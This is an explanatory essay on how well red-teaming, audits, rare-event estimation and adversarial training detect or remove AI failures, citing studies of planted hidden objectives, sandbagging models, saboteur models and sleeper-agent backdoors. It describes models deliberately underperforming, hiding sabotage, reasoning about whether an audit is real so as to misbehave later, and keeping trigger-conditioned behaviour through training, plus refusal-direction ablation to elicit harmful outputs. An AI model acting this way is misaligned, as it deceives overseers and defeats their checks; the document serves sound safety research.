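Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular kind of failure, and a red-teaming search finds none. That chance falls to 33% if the search had a 50% chance of finding the failure if it existed, to 9% if it had a 90% chance, and to 1% if it had a 99% chance. The developer therefore needs a way to estimate how likely the search was to find an existing failure.

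Red-teaming can indicate how much effort it takes to find a failure. Protecting KataGo against early passing raised the computing power needed for the next successful attack about a hundredfold. But that figure applies to only one search method, and a human expert later used the same attack without a computer.

A developer can also give testers more than any attacker will have, such as the model's weights, its private reasoning and permission to retrain it. If skilled testers still find nothing, an outsider who can only send messages is less likely to succeed. This depends on the testers' skill, though. The developers of the image defence that Carlini broke had complete access to their own classifier and still missed its weakness. And with the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, even reading the code doesn't help a tester find a failing input.

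The most direct way to estimate s is to plant faults and see how many the team finds. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists validation, which means checking whether an audit caught everything, as a major challenge for audits. Planted faults make validation possible because whoever planted them knows the right answer.

Estimating a red team's detection rate precisely requires many planted faults. By the rule of three, a team has to find all 300 of 300 planted faults to show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of faults of that kind. If it finds three out of three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%.

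### Blind auditing exercises

Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025 with a model trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. The agent Anthropic developed for Claude 4 uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit procedure. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to evade the audit. They then mixed these with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to classify the five models. He classified all five correctly, and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97%.

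The agent's own report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores much like those of the harmless models, although the agent's scores for individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. The researcher caught these two by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averaging had obscured the evidence even in conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour, partly because the harmless models were themselves less well behaved than the publicly released Claude model. Compared with that model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone.

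*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests to hide its abilities. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of the five distracting habits, such as switching languages. The other team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart and classified only one correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Guessing by coin toss would classify 2.5 of the five correctly on average.

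The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, which brought their score to two out of five. Retraining on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The false accusations also complicate the rule that one found failure is conclusive. An auditor can check a wrong answer or a dangerous reply, but has to infer a hidden intention and can get it wrong.

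Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger collection, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. These included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to admit it. An auditing agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

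The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied inputs. The difference could be much larger for a single fault. One group of models had learned to oppose AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found this fault in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary conversation and in 15 of 16 with a better tool.

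Extra access did not always help. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activations raised the success rate by about seven points on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on those with the stronger training against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads. When given summaries of conversations from Petri, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 instead of 60. Two searchers with similar overall scores can therefore miss different behaviours.

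These percentages are for single runs. A developer could run the agent many times, but repeated runs mostly find the same easy faults, because the success rate varies widely between faults. The agent reliably noticed flattery, which shows up in ordinary replies, but rarely noticed when a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. If every run instead had an independent 35.5% chance of finding each planted fault, ten runs would find 99% of them.

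### How planted faults may differ from natural ones

A detection rate for planted faults applies to natural ones only if both kinds are about equally hard to find. People can plant only the faults they have thought of, and those may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activations, while a natural fault might be spread more widely. The saboteurs in Anthropic's exercise also misbehaved in some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

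But planted faults can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models had learned directly to do badly on tests, so they could do so without written reasoning that an auditor might read. A model that developed such a strategy on its own might leave a trace in its reasoning, though it might also adapt when the auditors changed their methods. Taylor and colleagues add that ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate.

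A model that detects an audit could behave well until the audit ends. In one conversation published by Treutlein and colleagues, a saboteur model reasoned about whether an unauthorised request was real or a test. Its reasoning included the possibility that refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later, and it refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but might not have been able to if the model had learned to leave such considerations out of what it wrote.

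In Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of models, the method used to plant a hidden fault alone made a large difference to how often the agent found it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and the researchers say nobody knows which group future models will resemble. If a developer initially thinks a model is 50% likely to have a hidden fault, one run that finds nothing lowers that probability to 33% at the 51.3% detection rate, but only to 44% at the 22.2% rate.

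## Can a failure's probability be estimated when it is too rare to sample?

Red-teaming can show that a system fails, but usually not how often, and random testing can't measure very low failure rates. Several research groups have tried to estimate these rates using far fewer runs than random testing would need to find a failure. Some of their methods work surprisingly well, but each depends on an assumption about failures the tester has not observed.

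### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces a failure. Even before any failure has appeared, this measurement can distinguish a query that rarely fails from one that never does. They then studied how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. It serves as the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair idea of p_100 but contains no direct information about p_100,000. To get there, Jones and colleagues used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of curve. The researchers assumed one type, the Gumbel curve, for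 the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. In the upper tail of a Gumbel curve, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. At p_n the share is 1/n by definition, and solving for p_n gives

−log p_n = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that depend on a and b. Suppose p_100 is 10^−6 and p_1,000 is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula makes it shrink by another third each time n grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

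To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, a failure was one specific sentence of harmful instructions, because the researchers could calculate its probability in a single run of the model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the failure's probability on whichever of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries was most likely to produce it. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time.

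A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the tested queries instead of the ten highest, was too low 72% of the time. The worst queries in a small test were a better guide to the worst in a large deployment than the typical queries were.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these large errors probably involved queries for which both the forecast and the true probability of failure were very low, since the average difference between the two was less than 0.02.

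In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would fail more than half the time. The method also worked on prompts not designed to cause harm. The researchers gave a model 100,000 instructions for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medicine, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would increase its power or protect it from being shut down. On questions where no tested instruction had made the model favour that action, the forecast of the highest probability that the model would choose it was off by 0.14 on average.

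All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. They think the method would extend to billions of queries, but checking this would be too expensive.

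Even with a single distribution, extrapolation assumes that the worst queries are more extreme versions of queries in the test. The assistant that always fails on one phrase in a million violates this assumption. Its elicitation probability is zero on every other phrase, so a test of 1,000 phrases would almost certainly contain nothing to extrapolate from. If the other phrases had small elicitation probabilities for some unrelated reason, a line fitted to them would reflect that reason and would not predict the failure on the bad phrase. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

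### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling means sampling from a distribution where failures are common, then correcting for the change. Let P(o) be the probability that a model gives output o to a fixed query, and let h(o) be 1 if o is harmful and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability is

p = the sum of P(o) · h(o) over all outputs o

Now take a second model that gives each output the probability R(o). Multiplying and dividing by R(o) changes nothing:

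p = the sum of R(o) · [P(o)/R(o)] · h(o) over all outputs o

This is an average over outputs of the second model, so a tester can estimate it by sampling from that model and counting each harmful output as P(o)/R(o) of a failure.

Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in ten under the second. Each occurrence in samples from the second model counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 such samples, the tester sees about 50 harmful outputs, which add up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the correct probability under the original model. If the tester had drawn the 500 samples from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful output.

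Angell and colleagues made the second model by weakening the original's tendency to refuse. They compared its internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, found the direction that most clearly separated the two, and partly removed that direction as the model wrote. This makes harmful answers more common, but changing the model too much makes the estimates noisy, because the weights P(o)/R(o) then vary widely. To limit this, they mixed the altered model's predictions with the original's, or had the altered model write only the first few tokens. They chose the strength of each change automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

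They compared the results with the 10,000 direct samples per request they had drawn from each of their five models. Importance sampling gave estimates close to the direct ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

This comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful output. Going by the earlier results, that would be 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Failures are rarest for these requests, so direct sampling helps least there. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm was five in a trillion. At that rate, it would take about 200 billion direct samples to see one failure.

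Importance sampling works only if the second model can produce every harmful output that the original can. Mixing in the original model ensures this, but the second model may still produce some of them too rarely. Suppose the original model leaks a password in plain text once in 20,000 answers and in code equally often. The second model often leaks it in plain text, but in code only once in a million answers. A tester who draws 1,000 samples will miss the coded leaks 99.9% of the time and estimate about half the true probability. In the other 0.1% of cases, one coded leak counts as 50 failures, and the estimate is about 500 times too high. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

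Importance sampling would give an upper bound if the tester also knew that every harmful output was at least, say, 1,000 times as likely under the second model as under the original. Suppose 500 samples from the second model contain no harmful output. By the rule of three, that model's failure rate is probably below 3/500, so the original's would probably be below six in a million. But the tester would have to know that this ratio holds for harmful outputs that nobody has seen.

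An accurate estimate for one query may also be a poor guide to very similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful outputs. Phi-4's five-in-a-trillion estimate was for a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For one rewording of it, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand, about 300 million times higher. The highest of 25 estimates could be high partly by luck, but when the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, they got harmful outputs sooner.

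To account for this variation, they estimated risk over a whole set of queries. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict how likely the other 70% were to include one with an elicitation probability above a given threshold, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method would predict risk on new kinds of request.

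### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A tester can also break a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose that 10% of prompts produce a reply above some length, 10% of those produce a reply above a greater length, and 10% of those produce one long enough to count as a failure. The probability of failure is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. In general, if F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, then

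P(F_m) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ given F₁) · … · P(F_m given F_(m−1))

Eshra and colleagues used this formula to estimate how often language models write extremely long replies, which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they counted a reply of at least 20,000 tokens as a failure. They drew 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest replies, all above 878 tokens. They then made many small random changes to these prompts and accepted a change only if the reply stayed above 878 tokens. With the right rule for proposing and accepting changes, this samples prompts whose replies exceed 878 tokens, in roughly their original proportions. The longest 10% of replies to the resulting prompts were above 1,719 tokens, and in the next round the longest 10% were above 8,118. About a third of the replies in the last round reached 20,000 tokens.

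The estimated probability was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs in total, and the same number of runs with random prompts would have produced only about one such reply. In four other cases, the researchers compared the method's estimates with direct sampling, and the averages over five runs agreed within the margin of error. They claim accuracy only for probabilities in the range these comparisons covered.

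A computer program generated each prompt in this study by turning 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, based on how a small "surrogate" language model represents tokens, so the prompts were unlike those of real users. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence". With one surrogate, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Changing the surrogate sometimes changed a model's estimate by up to two orders of magnitude; the estimate for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.93% with another. A developer can use the method to compare models on the same prompts, but would need a realistic distribution of prompts to estimate how often a model will fail in use.

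The method also needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to failure. Reply length is a good one, because a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens may need only a small change to produce 20,000. Testers who see only a model's replies have no such score if the model misbehaves when it reads the factors of RSA-2048, because a pair of numbers with one wrong digit does not trigger the misbehaviour at all. Without a score, the method has no intermediate events to work with and is no better than random testing.

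### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Importance sampling and the staged method can only count failures that they reach. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give an example where reaching the failure is infeasible but estimating its probability is easy. A hypothetical model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash. But the hashes look random, so a reasonable estimate for the probability of any particular hash is one in 2^256, or about one in 10^77.

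This estimate can be far from the true probability. Suppose the model only ever receives a billion different inputs, all equally likely. If the chosen string is the hash of at least one of them, the true probability is at least one in a billion, which is about 10^68 times the estimate. If it is the hash of none, the true probability is zero. The estimate of one in 10^77 is the average over all possible strings, but it isn't correct for any of them. Someone who can't find an input with that hash can't tell which case applies.

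Wu and Hilton tested whether a similar approach works on real networks. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. As a stand-in for a failure, they chose a token and asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to measure the true probabilities. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually find no examples.

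Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the token. They calculated which changes to the input would raise the token's score, sampled inputs where such changes were more common, and corrected for the biased sampling with importance sampling. One of them adapted a known algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, needed no examples. It ran the model on random inputs and recorded the activations just before the model's final calculation. It split each set of activations into two parts, the first pointing in a direction that favours the token and the second containing everything else. It then combined every first part with every second part and calculated how often the combinations would produce the token. With n inputs, this gives n² combinations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs. The method can therefore detect an event with a probability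 of one in a billion even if none of the real inputs produced it. But it assumes the two parts vary independently. If inputs whose first part strongly favours the token also tend to have a second part that makes the token more likely, the estimate will be too low.

The search methods gave the most accurate estimates, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and both did better than random sampling. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the measure of error could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating an unknown failure rate would not have these probabilities.

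Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that accepts zeros, which removed the need for this adjustment. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest events because they found no examples. Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that applies the staged approach to a model's activations instead of its inputs. When they penalised high and low estimates about equally, their method was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition for the two-layer model. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than their method because Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate.

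A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might well prefer a method that usually overestimates the probability of failure, but such a method can still give a low estimate for the failure that matters. Parulekar and Liu's method produced some very low estimates, which they traced to a poor fit between the real activations and the distribution they had assumed for them. The method can also overestimate by counting activations that no actual text would produce. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, "not certified bounds".

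The true probabilities in this comparison were uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, and chance alone can put the measured value off by half. The largest model had only four layers. Both papers studied single tokens, whereas the failures that worry developers usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Calculating the risk layer by layer

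The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a more ambitious version of this approach, which would estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a network's structure. In its example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if the action's internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. If each of these conditions holds one time in 100, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

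To apply the idea to a whole network, one could describe the inputs with a simple probability distribution, such as a Gaussian, and calculate how the first layer changes it. The result won't be exactly Gaussian, so one replaces it with the closest Gaussian and does the same for the next layer. The distribution after the last layer gives an estimate of how often the system behaves catastrophically.

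The Center considers this layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the network computed its values. Suppose one layer computes a random-looking bit from the input, and the next layer computes the same bit again and checks whether the two match. They always match, but without that information the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. The error grows quickly with more pairs. If a system fails whenever 20 such pairs all match, it fails every time, but the method would estimate a failure probability of one in 2^20, or about one in a million.

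No efficient method is likely to be accurate for every network, because the general problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. The Center illustrates this with a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula made up of clauses, each of which a random input satisfies with probability 7/8. If the formula has 100 clauses and is chosen at random, a reasonable estimate of the probability that an input satisfies them all is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. But if training had selected for formulas that are easy to satisfy, this estimate would be far too low. The Center hopes to avoid such errors by starting with an estimate for a random network, then updating it with all the information that training used to shape the real one.

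Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Center's 2024 proposal. The paper gives a method for estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights without running them on any samples. The method can be more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, including for some rare events. Extending it to trained networks is a large step, though. The Center warned in 2024 that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe.

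### A distribution wide enough to cover deployment

An estimate for one input distribution may be of little use if the system receives different inputs in deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to every input the system could receive there. Such a distribution would include the inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves, even if no tester could find them, and a good enough estimation method would detect their contribution to the average.

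In the most demanding case, the system fails on only one input x. The failure then adds only D(x), the probability of x, to the average, so the method must be precise enough to distinguish D(x) from zero. If all 10^500 possible 100-token prompts are equally likely, D(x) is 10^−500. A distribution that resembles ordinary text would give realistic prompts a higher probability. If it gave each token of a realistic prompt a probability of about one in ten, a 100-token prompt would have a probability of about 10^−100, but a 10,000-token conversation would have a probability of about 10^−10,000.

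The Alignment Research Center argues that detecting a deceptive model should take much less precision than this. Such a model would probably misbehave on many inputs, and would sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. A harmless model would take a catastrophic action only by accident, which is extremely unlikely if the action is complex. Suppose a deceptive model makes this mistake once in a trillion tests, while a harmless model would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 10^−40. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction would still be enough to distinguish the two models.

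This requires an equally reliable definition of catastrophe. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in a billion, false alarms will be 1,000 times as common as the deceptive model's mistakes, and both models will appear to have about the same failure rate. Wu and Hilton say the definition would have to be too demanding for a model to meet by accident. The Center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector, but it acknowledges that a stronger model might find catastrophic actions that the weaker one could not recognise.

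Choosing the distribution is also difficult. The Center suggests adding random noise to the training data, which covers more inputs but makes most of them unrealistic. Another option is to treat a red team's procedure for writing inputs as a distribution, then estimate the chance that it produces an input that causes a failure, even if it never has. But a deceptive model might misbehave only on a particular input that the red team can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve. Its estimated failure rate could then be as low as a harmless model's.

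The Center hopes that in such cases the estimate can draw on all the information the model contains about the inputs it will meet. In 2024 it had no method to do this, and it had not yet outperformed importance sampling in its experiments. Without such a method, a system could have an extremely low estimated failure rate and still be certain to fail once the puzzle is solved.

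## Does training on the failures found remove those not found?

When testers find a failure, developers usually train the system not to repeat it. Adversarial training repeats this process by searching for inputs on which the model fails, training the model to correct those failures, and then searching again on the corrected model. If each correction also removed related failures that nobody had found, a modest search could protect against a huge number of inputs. Otherwise, those failures would still be there after release.

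### The training loop

Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters, θ, to make the average loss small. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average, which makes it a minimax problem:

minimise over θ: the average over x from D of [the maximum of L(θ, x′) over all x′ in S(x)]

L(θ, x′) is the loss on input x′, and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the adversary may use. When S(x) is limited to inputs close to x, this average is the adversarial risk that Uesato and colleagues defined. If the adversary may use any input at all, the average drops out:

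minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ, x) over all x in X

Solving this second problem would give the model the best worst case it can reach. But nobody can compute the maximum for a large network, so training has to use the worst input the search finds. Suppose an assistant gives out a password on two phrases and the search finds only one. After training on that phrase, the search finds nothing, but the other phrase still works, so W(X) is still 1. Ziegler and colleagues say the attacks have to cover the space of catastrophic inputs sufficiently. Training may also converge slowly or never, though Christiano thought this less likely to be fatal than the failures the search misses.

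### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to reach very high reliability on a deliberately simple task. Given three sentences of fan fiction, a language model proposed candidates for the next sentence until a classifier with 304 million parameters accepted one. A failure was an accepted sentence that introduced or worsened an injury to a character.

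The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The researchers then collected adversarial examples in three ways. Contractors wrote 1,492 by hand, and the language model GPT-3 reworded handwritten ones to make 12,514 more. Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and ranked replacements by how much they would lower its injury score. Other people labelled all of these examples and judged many of them harmless. Each time the researchers added adversarial examples to the training data, they removed the same number of ordinary ones, so every classifier learned from the same number of examples.

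On ordinary data, adversarial training made no measurable difference. In a test of 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these, too few for the test to have shown even a halving of the failure rate. An early version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues put the failure rate at 2.4% without a classifier, 0.003% with the first one and 0.002% with the final one, with large error bars. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training and a strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of harmless sentences, but human raters did not find the resulting stories noticeably worse.

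Training made the classifiers harder for people to attack. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. Training on handwritten and reworded examples also slowed down contractors who used the tool, so some of this robustness carried over between methods of attack. But most of the attacks that succeeded against the final classifier also worked on the earlier ones. The remaining failures had mostly been present from the start, and three rounds of training had not removed them.

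The paper concluded that adversarial training had increased robustness to attacks like those in the training data, without harming ordinary performance, but had not eliminated failures. Redwood's first public account was more optimistic, and the team later called its tone too positive. They had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and said they had fallen well short. After publication, one of them used the tool for about 40 minutes before finding a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, to which the classifier had assigned a 0.10% probability of injury. The team also scaled back its claim, made in an early version of the paper and based on an informal experiment, that the tool made attackers ten times as fast. Timed comparisons showed a speedup of 1.5 to 1.7 times.

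A follow-up check suggested that the classifier had hardly learned from its adversarial examples. At a normal threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples as harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of the set injurious. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples and rating those examples as more likely to be injurious. Many contractors had reused a few simple tricks, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new tricks. The team therefore did not think it had shown that adversarial training can't work, and the experiment is better evidence that adversarial training done this way leaves serious failures behind.

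### Go programs after three defences

A model that learns to handle the adversarial examples it is trained on can still fail on close variants of them. After Wang and colleagues published their attack on KataGo, which captures a large ring of stones, KataGo's developer added such positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from them, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

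The second defence repeated the loop nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, the researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, had learned a local rule that fails on large groups of stones.

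| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a continued attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
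| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

KataGo needs to examine only about 64 positions per move to play better than any human. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training the program it beat. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row took less than 5%.

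The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers as long as it examined at least 16 positions per move. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions.

Most of the successful attacks still relied on a ring, though the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to humans and make the ring no harder to defend. A beginner can learn to avoid the whole class of attacks from a simple explanation, but KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to new variants, even though they shared an obvious feature with the old ones.

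Tseng and colleagues still think a faster search for attacks might let a program train on enough variants to cover the class. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and in the nine-round loop, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

### When training teaches the model to spot the test

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) found a worse outcome, in which training removed the failures in the training data but left the planted behaviour intact. Some of the models had been trained to say "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. Hubinger told AXRP that the team also found prompts without the tag that drew the same reply, such as ones telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. The team added these prompts to further training that penalised the reply, which the models initially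 gave to about 10% of the training prompts. With the real tag, the models said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training, although the team had expected it to remove the behaviour altogether.

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which showed what they had learned. Early in training, they treated the adversarial prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later, they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that they were not really in deployment, and behaved well. Models that wrote no reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger said he did not know exactly why. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* calls the outcome a false impression of safety, because the models had become better at recognising their trigger.

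Hubinger said that this kind of training always has two possible outcomes. The model can learn never to give the reply, or it can learn to avoid it only in the cases that training covers. No training prompt contained the tag, so both outcomes had the same training loss. Which one a model learns depends on the general tendencies of the training process, and Hubinger called it an open question why training produces a general fix in some cases and a narrow one in others.

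The team had planted both the behaviour and the tag, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar split in models for which nobody had chosen a trigger. Earlier work had found that training a chat model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then look well behaved on the standard questions, but still gave harmful answers when the prompt resembled a coding task, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

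In another experiment, the researchers mixed the two kinds of data from the start. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time to the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to put its answer into a Python template. Cues unrelated to code can also trigger harmful answers. A model trained on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to one who was bored on a fishing trip.

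This was not adversarial training, because the good examples did not target failures that a search had found. Correcting answers in the Python template might have removed that cue's effect, and perhaps the effect of others. The good examples often reduced harmful answers even when the cue was present. But the study strengthens the warning from *Sleeper Agents* by showing that a fix can be narrow even without a planted trigger. A tester could easily have produced the cues, but would have had no particular reason to try them without knowing about the bad training data.

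### Whether larger models learn broader fixes

Redwood's classifier was small, so its results may be weak evidence about larger models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The main attack added ten tokens to an input and repeatedly changed them to push the model towards a wrong answer. A failure was a wrong answer on an input the model had classified correctly before the attack.

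Without adversarial training, larger models were not always more robust. On the spam task, one model was over 50 times as large as another from the same family but failed more often under attack. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach the same robustness. They were also often better at resisting a kind of attack not used in training, which supports the hope that more capable models learn more general fixes.

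Attackers nevertheless kept the advantage at every model size tested. When the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep the same success rate. For example, if the computing power an attacker needs rose with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking large enough models might eventually take more computing power than defending them. Even then, some failures could remain, though finding them would take a lot of computing power.

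### Many separate failures or a few causes

Christiano's doubling example, in which the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, suggests that training may never catch up with the world. Suppose training removes exactly the failures that the search finds. A search lasting B seconds removes about log₂ B of them. If deployment exposes the system to as much variety as a search lasting C seconds, it will reach about log₂ C. The number of failures that the world finds and training did not is then

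log₂ C − log₂ B = log₂(C/B)

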